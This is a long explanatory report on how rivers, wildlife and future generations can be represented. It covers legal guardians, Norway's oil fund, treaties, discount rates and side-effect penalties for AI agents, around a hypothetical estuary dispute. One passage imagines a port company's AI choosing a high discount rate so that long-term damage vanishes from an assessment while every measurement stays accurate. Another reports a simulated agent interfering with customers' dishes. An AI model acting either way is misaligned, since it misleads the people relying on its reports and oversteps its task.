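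Jakkel sees a general weakness in letting anyone sue. People often act only once damage has happened or is imminent, and success depends on whether a committed organisation takes up the case. No public body has the job of watching for harm. She adds that the most successful Ecuadorian cases have been small and local and have not threatened major government investments. Los Cedros is an exception, and it had an unusually determined municipality behind it. Re:wild's *Victory in Ecuador* reports that the same provincial court has since revoked the licence of ENAMI and the Chilean company Codelco for the large Llurimagua copper project, on grounds of both consultation and the rights of nature.

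A public agent could do some of the monitoring, but somebody would still have to decide to sue, pay the lawyers and bear the consequences if the case failed.

### Guardians by appointment

The Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017 made New Zealand's Whanganui River a legal person, with a person's rights, powers, duties and liabilities. The river's iwi (Māori tribes) and the Crown appoint two people to act for it, who together hold the office of Te Pou Tupua, the river's "face and voice". Lidia Cano-Pecharroman and Erin O'Donnell's 2024 paper *Relational representation* notes that the river's voice has a role in making policy as well as in holding people to account (the Open Legal Blog Archive reproduces the paper's introduction). The guardians can therefore take part before anyone has drawn up a project, when plans are easier to change.

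However, being able to speak for a river doesn't give its guardians a veto. Dredging at Whanganui received consent in 2025, eight years after the Act made the river a legal person. The consent alone doesn't prove that the guardians failed, since a guardian may accept some dredging in return for conditions that matter more for the river. But the estuary trust can't rely on legal personhood to protect the channel, because the port company could still deepen it if the estuary became a legal person.

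In 2017, an Indian court recognised the Ganges (Ganga) and the Yamuna as living and legal persons and made members of the government their guardians. Gurman and Kieser (2025), in *Who is entitled to speak for nature?*, trace the ruling to the rivers' holiness in Hinduism and their importance as a source of water. India's Supreme Court suspended the ruling. Gurman and Kieser describe it as overturned and attribute this to unclear definitions of guardianship and liability.

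Liability is a serious difficulty. Stone suggested that if rivers can collect damages, they might also have to pay them, for example when their floods destroy crops. He wondered whether the river, the mountains or the snow would be responsible when the Nile overflowed. An official who might have to answer for a flood has good reason to refuse the job. The Indian arrangement was also awkward for officials because they might have to challenge their own government.

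Spain's parliament combined several approaches for the Mar Menor, a coastal lagoon so degraded that its smell kept tourists away. A law of September 2022 made the lagoon and its basin a legal person. According to Gurman and Kieser, the law divides guardianship among three bodies. A Committee of Representatives includes public authorities and people from the towns on the shore. A Monitoring Commission consists of people who have already campaigned for the lagoon. A Scientific Committee provides independent experts. Article 6 of the law also allows any person or organisation to defend the lagoon and enforce its rights.

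Each half of this design is a backup for the other. A resident can go to court if the official guardians do nothing, and the guardians still have a duty to act if no resident has the time or money to sue. The drawback is that many people can claim to speak for the same lagoon, and they may want different things.

### The missing measurements

It is unclear whether legal rights and guardians have improved the condition of rivers and forests. Gurman and Kieser call the effect on the environment an open empirical question. Jakkel thinks appointed guardians offer much better protection in law and in principle, but says few researchers have systematically examined whether a river or forest was in better condition years later.

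Such research is hard because a government may grant rights to a river that is already in a terrible state, so a simple comparison with other rivers would make the rights look useless. A river may also recover because a factory closed rather than because of its rights. A convincing study would need records from long before the change in the law, and similar records from a river without rights. The trust's forty years of surveys would be valuable for this, whatever happens with its AI system.

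Some guardians protect nature without it having legal personhood. Gurman and Kieser include two for comparison, the Victorian Environmental Water Holder in Australia and the Oregon Water Trust in the United States. Both secure and manage water rights to keep rivers healthy. They don't have to persuade a judge that a river has interests of its own, because the law already recognises the right to use the water. But such bodies can protect only what they can acquire, and no one can buy a right to, for example, a snail's continued existence.

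### A Nature Guardian in Wales

Wales has tried the weakest form of guardian, a person who speaks for nature in meetings but has no special powers outside them. *Report calls for nature to 'have a seat at the table' in decision-making* (Johannes, 2026) describes a six-month pilot at the National Infrastructure Commission for Wales, which advises on areas such as energy and transport. Elspeth Jones served as Nature Guardian in the pilot, the first of its kind at a UK public body.

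In its January 2026 report, the commission argued that without a change nature would remain "an affected party rather than a recognised stakeholder". Jones said that including nature could "shift perspectives and challenge assumptions". That is plausible and fits the results of the Japanese experiment with student representatives. But the people praising the pilot also ran it, and Johannes mentions no recommendation that changed because of her presence.

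Asked about the proposals, the Welsh Government referred to earlier correspondence in which the minister Huw Irranca-Davies said it did "not intend to progress the recommendation" to make nature a key stakeholder "at this time". He said existing laws already provided a clear framework for taking nature into account. The commission's chair, David Clubb, wrote in a comment below the article that he was optimistic the pilot would continue. The new government may take a different view.

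The request was modest, since a Nature Guardian cannot stop a road and Wales already had a commissioner for future generations. The refusal therefore suggests that a public body could fairly easily adopt such a role for its own meetings, but that a government will be more careful about accepting it as a principle for every decision. The estuary trust could appoint someone to speak for the snail tomorrow, but it could not make the council listen to that person.

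### Who is competent to speak for a river?

A guardian who does get a hearing must explain why anyone should believe they speak for the river. Gurman and Kieser compared 12 initiatives, using legal documents and earlier studies, and found three grounds people had given for trusting the guardians. Some guardians have political authority because they belong to a government or an elected body. Some have a history of care for the place, as many Indigenous communities and campaigners do. Others have expert knowledge.

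Officials, scientists and local communities each have a weakness as guardians. Officials may be replaced after an election by others who see the river differently. Scientists can measure harm but have no special authority to decide how much is acceptable. People who have lived beside a river for generations may know it better than anyone, but Gurman and Kieser warn against assuming that Indigenous people are naturally in harmony with nature. That assumption revives the colonial myth of the noble savage and forces real communities, which have their own disagreements and interests, into a role defined by outsiders.

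Combining the three seems sensible, and Gurman and Kieser think that arrangements that do, such as those for the Whanganui and the Mar Menor, look more robust. But the evidence is thin, because only two of the 12 initiatives, in India and Bangladesh, relied on political authority alone, and only the Indian one is reported to have been struck down.

A deeper objection applies to anyone speaking for those who cannot reply. Gurman and Kieser cite the philosopher John O'Neill, who argues that such a representative can rely only on knowledge of the others' interests and often special care for them. O'Neill also points out that people once used similar reasoning to let husbands represent their wives. Unlike a river, the wives could eventually object.

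Cano-Pecharroman and O'Donnell try to avoid this problem by redefining representation. Melbourne Law School's *How do we speak for nature?* summarises their three categories. When people speak *about* a river, it has no voice. When they speak *for* it, a guardian or trustee represents it. When they speak *with* it, they rely on a relationship close enough for the river to express its own agency, which can take generations to develop. O'Donnell says speaking with the river would end "environmental paternalism", in which people decide what they believe is best for it, and give it "space to be a river".

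This is hard to accept literally, since a river doesn't hold views about a quay, but it can be read more practically. A river floods some fields and not others, moves its banks, and drops its silt in particular places. People who have watched it for a long time can let these patterns guide a decision, instead of starting with a plan and asking how much harm the river can withstand. On the estuary, that might mean finding out where mud is already building up before choosing a site for the quay.

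Knowledge gained from living in a place remains difficult to check. If a guardian says that dredging will kill the snails, the port company can ask for the surveys. If someone says that a lifetime beside the estuary has taught them that the quay is wrong, an outsider has much less to examine. Other people who know the place can contradict them, which is a safeguard in a large community but not in one family or a small campaign group. The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu, whose work the paper builds on, has a broader worry. In a passage the paper quotes, he sees a "strong anti-democratic potential" in rights of nature, because a right leaves little room for discussion and nature can always be presented as more important than the people who disagree.

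An AI system that speaks in the first person as the river is still speaking for it, in words that depend on its makers and its data, so it would not settle who speaks for nature. The trust's system could have a strong claim to knowledge if it worked from forty years of surveys, but authority would have to come from whoever appoints the trustees, and care from people who have lived beside the mud. Gurman and Kieser offer no rule for choosing between the surveys, the trustees and the neighbours if they conflicted, and they doubt that the dispute over who speaks for nature can ever be resolved.

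## Why have some funds, land protections and treaties lasted while others failed?

A guardian who speaks for a river has to win each dispute as it comes up. Governments have sometimes tried instead to settle a question once and make it hard for later officials to reopen, using savings funds, land protections and treaties. Some of these arrangements have outlasted the politicians who agreed to them by decades, while others failed within a generation.

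### Norway's oil fund

Norway puts the state's net income from petroleum into the Government Pension Fund Global, which invests abroad. If the government spent all the proceeds instead, later generations would have neither the oil and gas nor the money. Each year the government withdraws enough to cover the gap between its spending and its non-petroleum income. In its 2026 white paper on the fund, the government describes its aim as ensuring that petroleum wealth "benefits both current and future generations".

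A spending rule limits these withdrawals. Over time they should follow the fund's expected return after inflation, which the government estimates at 3 percent a year. If the estimate is right, withdrawing 3 percent leaves the fund's purchasing power intact even without new oil income. Withdrawing 5 percent would shrink it by about 2 percent a year, and after fifty years only about a third would remain. The white paper adds that withdrawals in a normal year should be well below 3 percent, to keep a reserve for a recession or market crash.

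The fund held 22,683 billion kroner at the end of June 2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. That is about 4 million kroner for each person in Norway. The government proposed to withdraw 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, up from 583.4 billion in 2026 (Solsvik and Wagner, *Norwegische Regierung will mehr Geld aus Staatsfonds entnehmen*, 2026). Both figures come to about 2.7 percent of the fund, which is not far below the limit. In November the government and its allies in parliament agreed to use another 7.4 billion, in a deal that also included cheaper diesel and monthly travel passes (Teknisk Ukeblad, *Budsjettavtalen*, 2026). Nobody in those negotiations represented Norwegians not yet born, yet the bargaining raised the withdrawal by only about 1 percent.

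The rule has little legal protection because it is a guideline that a parliamentary majority could loosen. The main revision so far has tightened it, with the government lowering the expected return from 4 percent to 3 in 2017. According to the white paper, the rule has lasted because successive governments and parliaments have broadly supported it.

Those governments have had a fairly easy time, though, because the fund kept growing and the same percentage let them spend more. Withdrawals now pay for about 27 percent of the central government budget. If the fund lost a quarter of its value, withdrawing the same amount would take 3.6 percent of the fund instead of 2.7 percent. The rule allows for that in a crisis, but a long slump would force ministers to choose between cutting services and using up savings that belong partly to future generations. Norway has not yet faced that choice with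 a budget this dependent on the fund.

### The fund's ethical rules

Parliament also gave the fund a duty to people outside Norway. According to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025), parliament had unanimously affirmed that earning returns for current and future generations and not owning companies that contribute to serious violations of ethical norms were equally important objectives. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies and recommended which to exclude. The central bank's board made the decisions and usually followed the advice.

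In the summer of 2025, Norway's oil fund followed the council's advice and sold its shares in several Israeli companies and in Caterpillar, the American bulldozer maker. The Trump administration objected to the Caterpillar sale. Weeks later, on 4 November, parliament voted 85 to 17 to change the fund's divestment rules, as Bloomberg's *Norway Lawmakers Back Raising the Bar for Oil Fund Divestments* (2025) reports. Three days later, the finance ministry replaced the rules with temporary guidelines.

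Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg said he wanted to avoid a forced sale of shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for the Israeli government, according to The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules to avoid selling Big Tech* (2025). Cecilie Hellestveit, who resigned from the council in protest, said in Bloomberg's *Norway Big Tech Holdings Weren’t at Risk, Ex-Ethics Adviser Says* (2025) that the decision "had no root in reality". The government denies that it acted out of fear of offending the United States, where the fund has more than half of its assets.

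Stoltenberg's better argument is that the fund's holdings are concentrated. He told Reuters, in an interview carried in MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, that ten companies make up more than 20 percent of the share portfolio, so excluding one of them could cost far more than past exclusions did. Norges Bank Investment Management, the part of the central bank that runs the fund, calculates that ethical exclusions have lowered the annual return on its share index by only 0.03 percentage points since 2006. That loss came from excluding companies for what they make, mainly weapons. Excluding companies for their conduct raised returns slightly, and the exclusions for severe environmental damage helped most. But the fund's record includes no sale of a company the size of Microsoft, so it can't show what such a sale would cost.

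The temporary guidelines bar the council from recommending new exclusions and the bank from imposing them. The council may still recommend lifting old exclusions, and the bank may lift them. The council can also send the bank the names of companies that deserve attention. MyJoyOnline reported in October 2026 that no divestments had followed during the suspension.

A government-appointed committee delivered its proposals for the ethical framework of Norway's oil fund on 15 October 2026 (Norwegian government, *Utvalg som skal vurdere det etiske rammeverket for Statens pensjonsfond utland*, 2026). The central bank would take on more responsibility for following up companies (NHH, *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics*, 2026). The fund's ethics council would keep assessing risks but permanently lose its right to recommend exclusions. The council's head, Brandtzæg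 (ABC Color, *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza*, 2026), says he will resign if the government adopts this. The government plans to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

The Norwegian fund has thus kept its commitment to future Norwegians, while politicians have suspended its commitment to people in other countries. American pressure is probably part of the reason. The spending rule is also easier to check, because it produces a number that any journalist can verify, whereas deciding whether a bulldozer maker contributes to human rights violations takes months of investigation and leaves room for argument. And Norwegian voters have children who will inherit the fund, but the people the exclusions were meant to help live elsewhere and cannot vote in Norway.

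### AI screening at the fund

In 2025, the same year that politicians stopped the ethical exclusions, the fund's managers became better at finding misconduct. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, began using large language models to screen every company on its first day in the share portfolio. The models search public sources, look further when they find a warning sign, and summarise the results. Within 24 hours of an investment, they flag possible links to forced labour, corruption or fraud. The managers find this most useful for small companies in emerging markets, where the only report of a scandal may be in a local-language newspaper. A person always reviews the information before the fund acts on it.

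The fund says it sold several of the flagged holdings before other investors reacted. Its monitoring led it to sell or avoid 58 companies in 2025, 19 of them over human rights and five over biodiversity and ecosystems. That total also includes results from quarterly reviews and industry studies, so it doesn't measure what the AI tools contributed.

This system comes close to a public agent, since a public body runs it for a fund that belongs partly to people not yet born, although it advises and does not negotiate. But the fund's mandate is financial, so it can sell its shares in a polluting company if it expects the pollution to hurt the share price. Since November 2025 it has been unable to exclude a profitable polluter simply because of the damage the company does. Earlier warnings don't help the people downstream if staff may consider only whether the shares will fall.

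### Alaska and Nauru

Alaska gave its oil money stronger legal protection than Norway did. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may use the fund's principal only for investments that produce income. Changing that rule would take a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature, followed by a referendum.

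The constitution protects the fund's principal but not its earnings, which legislators can spend by a simple majority. A 2018 law limits yearly withdrawals to about 5 percent of the fund's average value over several earlier years, but the legislature can amend that law like any other. In mid-2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, and the state planned to withdraw about $3.8 billion over the following year. Withdrawing 5 percent a year is sustainable only if the fund earns 5 percent after inflation, a much more optimistic assumption than Norway's. The constitution also doesn't require the principal to keep up with inflation. At 3 percent inflation, the principal would lose half its purchasing power in about 23 years unless legislators kept adding to it.

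Since 1982 Alaska has paid eligible residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings, which gives several hundred thousand people a reason to notice what politicians do with the fund. When Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half, opponents sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete with other spending in each year's budget, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger payments. But the campaigners were defending the dividend rather than the fund, and larger payments now leave less for Alaskans born in 2060, so the fund's most loyal supporters can also threaten it.

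Nauru, a Pacific island with about 10,000 people, had a similar plan. Companies stripped most of its interior for phosphate, which farmers abroad used as fertiliser. After independence in 1968, the government put part of the royalties into a trust for when the phosphate ran out. By the early 1990s the trust held more than A$1 billion.

Nauru's governments then spent more than they earned and borrowed against the trust's assets. They made bad investments and published little about them. Public money went into a musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks of opening in London in 1993. When Nauru could not repay its loans in 2004, receivers took over its foreign properties, including a 52-storey tower in Melbourne. By then, most of the fund and most of the phosphate were gone.

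Nauru's trust had an income and a purpose that hardly anyone disputed, but it lacked a published limit to show Nauruans each year how much of their children's money the government was using. Its borrowing also bypassed the protection a trust normally provides, because a lender can seize assets that a minister has no right to spend. In 2015 Nauru began a new fund with Australia and other donors. Because the donors help oversee it, a future government would have to deal with them before raiding it.

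### Parks that shrink

A legislature can't spend a national park the way it can spend a fund, but it can shrink the park or allow construction inside it. Congress created Yosemite National Park in California in 1890, removed about a third of it in 1905 after pressure from mining and timber interests, and in 1913 let San Francisco dam one of the remaining valleys.

In *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Rachel Golden Kroner and colleagues counted legal changes that weakened the rules inside a protected area, shrank it or abolished it. They found 3,749 cases in 73 countries between 1892 and 2018. Governments removed protection from about 520,000 square kilometres, an area slightly larger than Spain, and weakened the rules on another 1.66 million. About 62 percent of the cases involved industrial projects such as mines, oil wells, large farms, roads and dams.

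Some 78 percent of the cases have happened since 2000. This does not prove that governments have become less committed to protecting land, because there are many more protected areas to weaken than in 1950 and recent laws are easier to find. Some reversals also return land to people the state evicted to create the park, so not every reversal is a loss. Even so, the large share of cases involving industrial projects suggests that legal protection often lasts only until somebody finds a profitable use for the land, and a park has to survive every such proposal.

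### Public trusts and easements

American courts use the public trust doctrine to limit what legislators may give away. Under the doctrine, a state holds tidal land and the beds of navigable waters on behalf of the public and cannot simply dispose of them like other property. In 1869 the Illinois legislature granted a railway company more than a thousand acres of the bed of Lake Michigan, along Chicago's harbour. The legislature repealed the grant four years later, and the Supreme Court upheld the repeal in *Illinois Central Railroad v. Illinois* (1892). The court reasoned that a state cannot abandon its trust over such waters, just as it cannot give up its police powers.

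The doctrine can also reopen old decisions. Los Angeles had held licences since 1940 to take water from the streams that feed Mono Lake, and the lake was shrinking. In *National Audubon Society v. Superior Court* (1983), California's Supreme Court ruled that the state had a continuing duty to consider the lake, even after granting the licences. The state reconsidered them and in 1994 ordered Los Angeles to take less water until the lake rose to a set level. Thirty years later, the lake was still several feet below that level.

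On a tidal estuary in an American state, the trust could argue that the public trust doctrine covers the mudflats. The port company could also invoke the doctrine, because navigation and commerce are among its oldest purposes. The doctrine would stop the state from giving the mudflats away lightly, but it would not settle whether building a quay or protecting the snail was the better use.

A conservation easement is a private agreement in which a landowner sells or donates the right to build on the land. A public body or land trust takes over that right so that nobody can use it. This is cheaper than buying the land outright. The restriction stays with the land, so it binds later buyers who never agreed to it, and the holder can sue an owner who breaks it.

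The guardian of a land protection also has to be willing to enforce it. In 1993 a couple in Johnson County, Wyoming, gave the county an easement that bound all future owners of a ranch of about a thousand acres. Later owners learned that a company might drill for gas there and asked to be released, and in 2002 the county gave them the easement. A local resident sued. In *Hicks v. Dowd* (2007), Wyoming's Supreme Court held that he had no standing and that the state's attorney general was the proper person to enforce a charitable trust. Christopher Stone proposed roughly the same supervision for the guardians of rivers, and it depends on the attorney general taking an interest.

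### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol's success is striking because no higher legislature or police force can make countries keep their agreements with one another. The ozone layer shields life from ultraviolet radiation, and governments signed the treaty in 1987 to protect it from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans.

The first version of the Montreal Protocol, agreed in 1987, required only a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs, which was too little. But it also required expert panels to review the science at least every four years, and it let member countries vote to tighten the schedule for chemicals already on the list. These votes bound all members without a new round of ratification. Because of these rules, the negotiators did not have to know in advance how large a cut would be enough. In 1990 the members agreed to end production of the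 main CFCs in richer countries by 2000, and in 1992 they changed the deadline to 1996.

Members also stopped trading the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its customers. From 1990 a shared fund paid developing countries to switch. Morris and Peng, who compare environmental institutions as possible models for AI governance, credit the treaty's success to this design rather than to moral appeal. Concentrations of the main ozone-depleting chemicals have fallen since the treaty took effect.

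A later breach shows how monitoring and enforcement work together. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although countries reported almost no production. Air samples can reveal production that has been hidden from inspectors, and other researchers used samples from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China's government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell again.

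The Montreal Protocol succeeded because of its circumstances as well as its design. Only a few companies made most CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. Governments could phase out the chemicals without asking their citizens to give up refrigerators.

### The biodiversity treaty

The Convention on Biological Diversity, signed in 1992, had no such advantages. Farming, fishing, logging and building all destroy habitats, and land has no substitute. In 2010 the convention's members adopted twenty goals for 2020, the Aichi targets. In 2020 its secretariat concluded that the world had fully met none of them and partly met six.

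Many of the targets were too vague to enforce. One asked governments and businesses to have taken steps towards sustainable production, or to have put plans in place for it, which almost any ministry could claim to have done. Morris and Peng point out that no single indicator captures biodiversity loss, which makes failure easier to hide. They add that the convention never developed a way to hold countries accountable for missing targets.

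Better measurement would not have been enough. One precise target called for protecting 17 percent of land and 10 percent of the sea. Countries came close to the figure for land, partly by protecting places that nobody was about to develop. People direct their effort toward whatever a target measures, and this one measured area rather than living animals and plants.

The biodiversity convention is closer to the norm than the ozone treaty. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, synthesizes 224 studies of what treaties achieved. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently worked. In other fields, such as the environment and human rights, enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. These averages hide exceptions like the Montreal Protocol, and it is hard to know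 what countries would have done without a treaty. But the difference between trade and the other fields makes sense, because a country that breaks a trade agreement hurts foreign exporters, who complain to a government that can retaliate. The wildlife harmed when a country drains a wetland has no such recourse.

### Four features and their exceptions

The arrangements that lasted tend to share four features, though none fully has all four, and each feature has failed somewhere.

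An institution with its own income does not have to ask its opponents for money, whereas the Welsh commissioner for future generations does. The Norwegian and Alaskan funds have their own income. Nauru's trust did too, but its wealth made it a target and was used as security for loans. The Montreal Protocol's fund has managed well enough while relying on donor governments to refill it every few years. An independent income seems to help most when somebody also limits how the institution can spend or pledge it.

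Outsiders can raise the alarm when a breach is measurable, as it is with Norway's percentage limit on spending from its oil fund and with atmospheric readings of CFC-11. Canada's emissions were also publicly known to be far above its target under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, but the embarrassment did not stop the government from announcing in 2011 that it was leaving.

Leaving the Montreal Protocol would have cut Canada off from trade in the controlled chemicals, whereas leaving Kyoto mostly brought it criticism. Commitments therefore seem to last when leaving them is hard, and Alaska's constitution makes it hard in another way, by barring legislators from spending its fund's principal. However, Norway's parliament could loosen its fund's spending rule with a single vote and hasn't done so in a quarter of a century. Habit and reputation can apparently restrain spending somewhat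 as a law would, at least while the fund keeps growing. Alaska's legal protection is stronger but incomplete, since legislators can still spend the earnings that would have kept up the principal's value. The estuary trust should therefore worry less about the strength of its restrictions than about what they leave open, such as the power to borrow, to amend an easement or to replace the survey methods.

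Finally, somebody alive has to want the arrangement to continue. Alaskans defend their dividend, and makers of substitute chemicals had reason to support the end of CFCs. Supporters can still lose, as when President Trump cut the Bears Ears National Monument in Utah by about 85 percent in 2017, although five Native American tribes had campaigned for it. President Biden restored it in 2021, so its size now depended on who had won the last election. Supporters may also want something slightly different from what the absent party needs, as in Alaska. On the estuary, several thousand households have a reason to defend the marsh because it keeps floods out of their homes. If the port company offered them a good sea wall, they might reasonably accept it, and the snail would lose the only voters on its side.

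## How can the interests of absent parties be written into an AI system's objective?

Norway's spending rule is essentially a single percentage, and the estuary trust would need instructions almost as definite before it handed work to an AI system. Economists and computer scientists have both tried to express concern for later losses in formulas. All of these formulas still require value judgments, but they make it clear where those judgments are made.

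### A million dollars in a hundred years

The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a later benefit or harm counts as smaller than a present one. Economists convert a future harm into a present value like this:

present value = harm / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. A harm of $1 million in 100 years has a present value of about $1,150 at 7 percent and about $138,000 at 2 percent, so the same harm counts about 120 times as much at the lower rate. If the trust could prevent it by spending $50,000 on the marsh today, that would be worthwhile only at rates below about 3 percent. If the port company's AI system is allowed to choose the rate, it can pick one high enough to leave most of the next century's damage out of the total in an environmental statement, while reporting every measurement accurately.

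Many economists derive the rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, who published a mathematical theory of saving in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

The first term, δ (delta), is pure time preference, which discounts a harm only because it comes later. Ramsey called this practice "ethically indefensible". Some economists accept a small δ to allow for the chance that a catastrophe leaves nobody to be harmed. The term g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

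Two well-known studies of climate change show how much these choices matter. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government set δ at 0.1 percent, η at 1 and growth at 1.3 percent, which gives a rate of 1.4 percent. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2, which gives a rate of 5.5 percent if growth is 2 percent. The $1 million harm is then worth about $249,000 today on Stern's figures and $4,700 on Nordhaus's. Choosing a growth rate is at least partly forecasting, but data cannot settle δ, and η is partly an ethical judgment about how much to favour the poor.

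There are good reasons for a positive discount rate. If people in 2126 are several times richer than people today, asking today's poor to make sacrifices for them is hard to defend. Also, $1,150 invested at 7 percent a year would grow to about $1 million in a century and could pay for the damage. With a rate of zero, even a tiny benefit that lasted forever would outweigh almost any sacrifice now, and every later generation would face the same demand.

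These reasons fit some absent parties better than others. The argument from investment holds only if somebody sets the money aside and leaves it alone, which Nauru's governments failed to do, and only if money can replace the loss. The argument from growth does not apply to the snail, which will not get richer. If mudflats become scarcer while other goods become plentiful, each remaining hectare should count for more over time. The growth term can also be negative. If the people behind the marsh became 1 percent poorer every year, Stern's values for δ and η would give a discount rate of −0.9 percent, and the $1 million harm would count as about $2.5 million today.

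### Why the rate might fall over time

Nobody knows what the right discount rate will be over a century. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this uncertainty is a reason to use lower rates for more distant harms. Suppose that 7 percent and 2 percent are equally likely to be right. The $1 million harm has a present value of $1,150 at the first rate and $138,000 at the second. Weitzman averaged these present values, which gives about $69,600 and corresponds to a single rate of 2.7 percent. Averaging the rates instead would give 4.5 percent and a present value of about $12,300. For a harm ten years away, Weitzman's method gives 4.2 percent. The combined rate gets closer to 2 percent as the harm gets more remote, because the present value at 7 percent becomes so small that the lower rate dominates the average.

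Another economist, Christian Gollier, pointed out that if one averages the future value of an investment made today, the discount rate seems to rise with time instead. He and Weitzman resolved the conflict in a 2010 paper, which concluded that the rate should decline once the calculation allows for risk and for the way people adjust their spending.

Some governments have adopted declining discount rates. The British Treasury's 2003 guidance started at 3.5 percent, falling to 3 percent from year 31, 2.5 percent from year 76 and lower rates after that. This schedule raises the present value of the $1 million harm from about $32,000 to about $51,000, enough to justify the $50,000 of work on the marsh. The trust could write a similar schedule into its AI system's mandate and require the system to report when a slightly different rate would reverse its advice.

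### When waiting beats building

A discount rate determines how much a later loss counts, but not when to make an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed that preserving a place can have extra value if people may learn more about it later.

Suppose the quay would earn £40 million in its first ten years and £80 million after that. It would also destroy mud that has value only in the later period, either £10 million or £190 million with equal probability. A ten-year survey will show which. (All these amounts are invented present values.) Building now would earn £120 million and destroy mud with an expected value of £100 million, so the expected gain is £20 million, compared with nothing from never building. The council could also wait ten years, give up the first £40 million, and build only if the mud proves to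 be worth little.

| Decision | Mud worth £10 million | Mud worth £190 million | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | Gain of £110 million | Loss of £70 million | Gain of £20 million |
| Survey, then decide | Gain of £70 million | No gain or loss | Gain of £35 million |
| Never build | No gain or loss | No gain or loss | No gain or loss |

Waiting is £15 million better on average because the council can still build after waiting but cannot restore the mud after building. This result does not require anyone to dislike risk or care especially about snails. But if the chance that the mud is very valuable is below about 36 percent, the council should build at once. Above about 61 percent, building now would lose money on average anyway. A simple comparison of building with not building gives the wrong answer only between those figures.

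The OECD gives three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A conservation body can easily neglect the last. If nobody carries out the survey, the council will know no more in ten years than it does now, and waiting will have cost £20 million. A trust that asks for a delay should therefore say what it will find out and by when.

The port company could use the same reasoning. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares the idea with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on irreversible business investments. A quay is such an investment, because the company can't recover the concrete if trade falls, so the two sides may sometimes agree that waiting is sensible.

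An AI system that planned over both periods would recommend waiting, even without an instruction to protect nature. But it would need advance information about the second decision, including what it would be about, and nobody can list everything that future generations might want to do with an estuary.

### Keeping later tasks possible

Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward, have faced a similar problem. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, gave the agent an additional reward for leaving the world in a state where it could still do other things:

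extra reward = β × D × Σ F(i) × V(i)

F(i) is the probability that task i comes next, and V(i) is how well the agent could do that task from the present state. Σ means adding up over all the tasks, and β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. D is 1 when the current task has finished and a small fraction before that. V(i) is γ^n if task i takes n steps, where γ (gamma) is slightly below 1, and zero if the task has become impossible. With four equally likely tasks, each ten steps away, and a γ of 0.99, the sum is about 0.90. It falls to 0.68 if the agent breaks something that one of the tasks needs.

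The number γ acts as a discount rate, and an engineer may set it without thinking about future generations. If an agent planned in daily steps with a γ of 0.99, a harm one year away would count for less than 3 percent of the same harm today. Krakovna and colleagues interpret γ differently, as the probability that the current task continues for another step. That interpretation is reasonable for a robot's working day, but it doesn't justify neglecting people born in 2100.

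Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, simulated boards where an agent moves between squares. They compared it with a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting position. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Any push made the exact starting position unreachable, so the simpler reward gave the agent no reason to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it got stuck. The future-task agent took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. A port company's agent could behave like the one with the simpler reward. Any dredging is irreversible to some extent, so a rule that only distinguishes reversible from irreversible actions would treat deepening a channel the same as burying the last snails.

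In a simulated sushi restaurant, the future-task agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because an uneaten dish kept more tasks possible. To prevent such interference, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent no credit for preserving tasks that would have become impossible if the agent had done nothing.

This correction suits the port company's system, which should not manage the whole estuary, but it could be disastrous for a public agent. If the company will bury the mud unless the trust objects, the mud is gone in the default future, and the trust's agent gets no reward for saving it. The trust would need a different point of comparison, such as the estuary as it was when first surveyed forty years ago. Choosing that point is a political decision, because people who want to restore the larger marsh of 1800 could object to it as strongly as the port does.

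The timing of the comparison also matters. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that imagines how its actions would affect others and receives a penalty for negative changes. At every step, it compares the result of acting with the result of doing nothing at that moment. This avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for one action, but Krakovna and colleagues had already shown that step-by-step comparison can miss delayed harm. In their example, an agent leaves home with the door open, and the wind later knocks over a vase. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if it does nothing more, so the penalty gives it no incentive to go back and shut the door. Similarly, dredging can change currents in ways that erode a marsh years later. If the comparison restarts every year, the erosion is soon counted as something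 that would have happened anyway.

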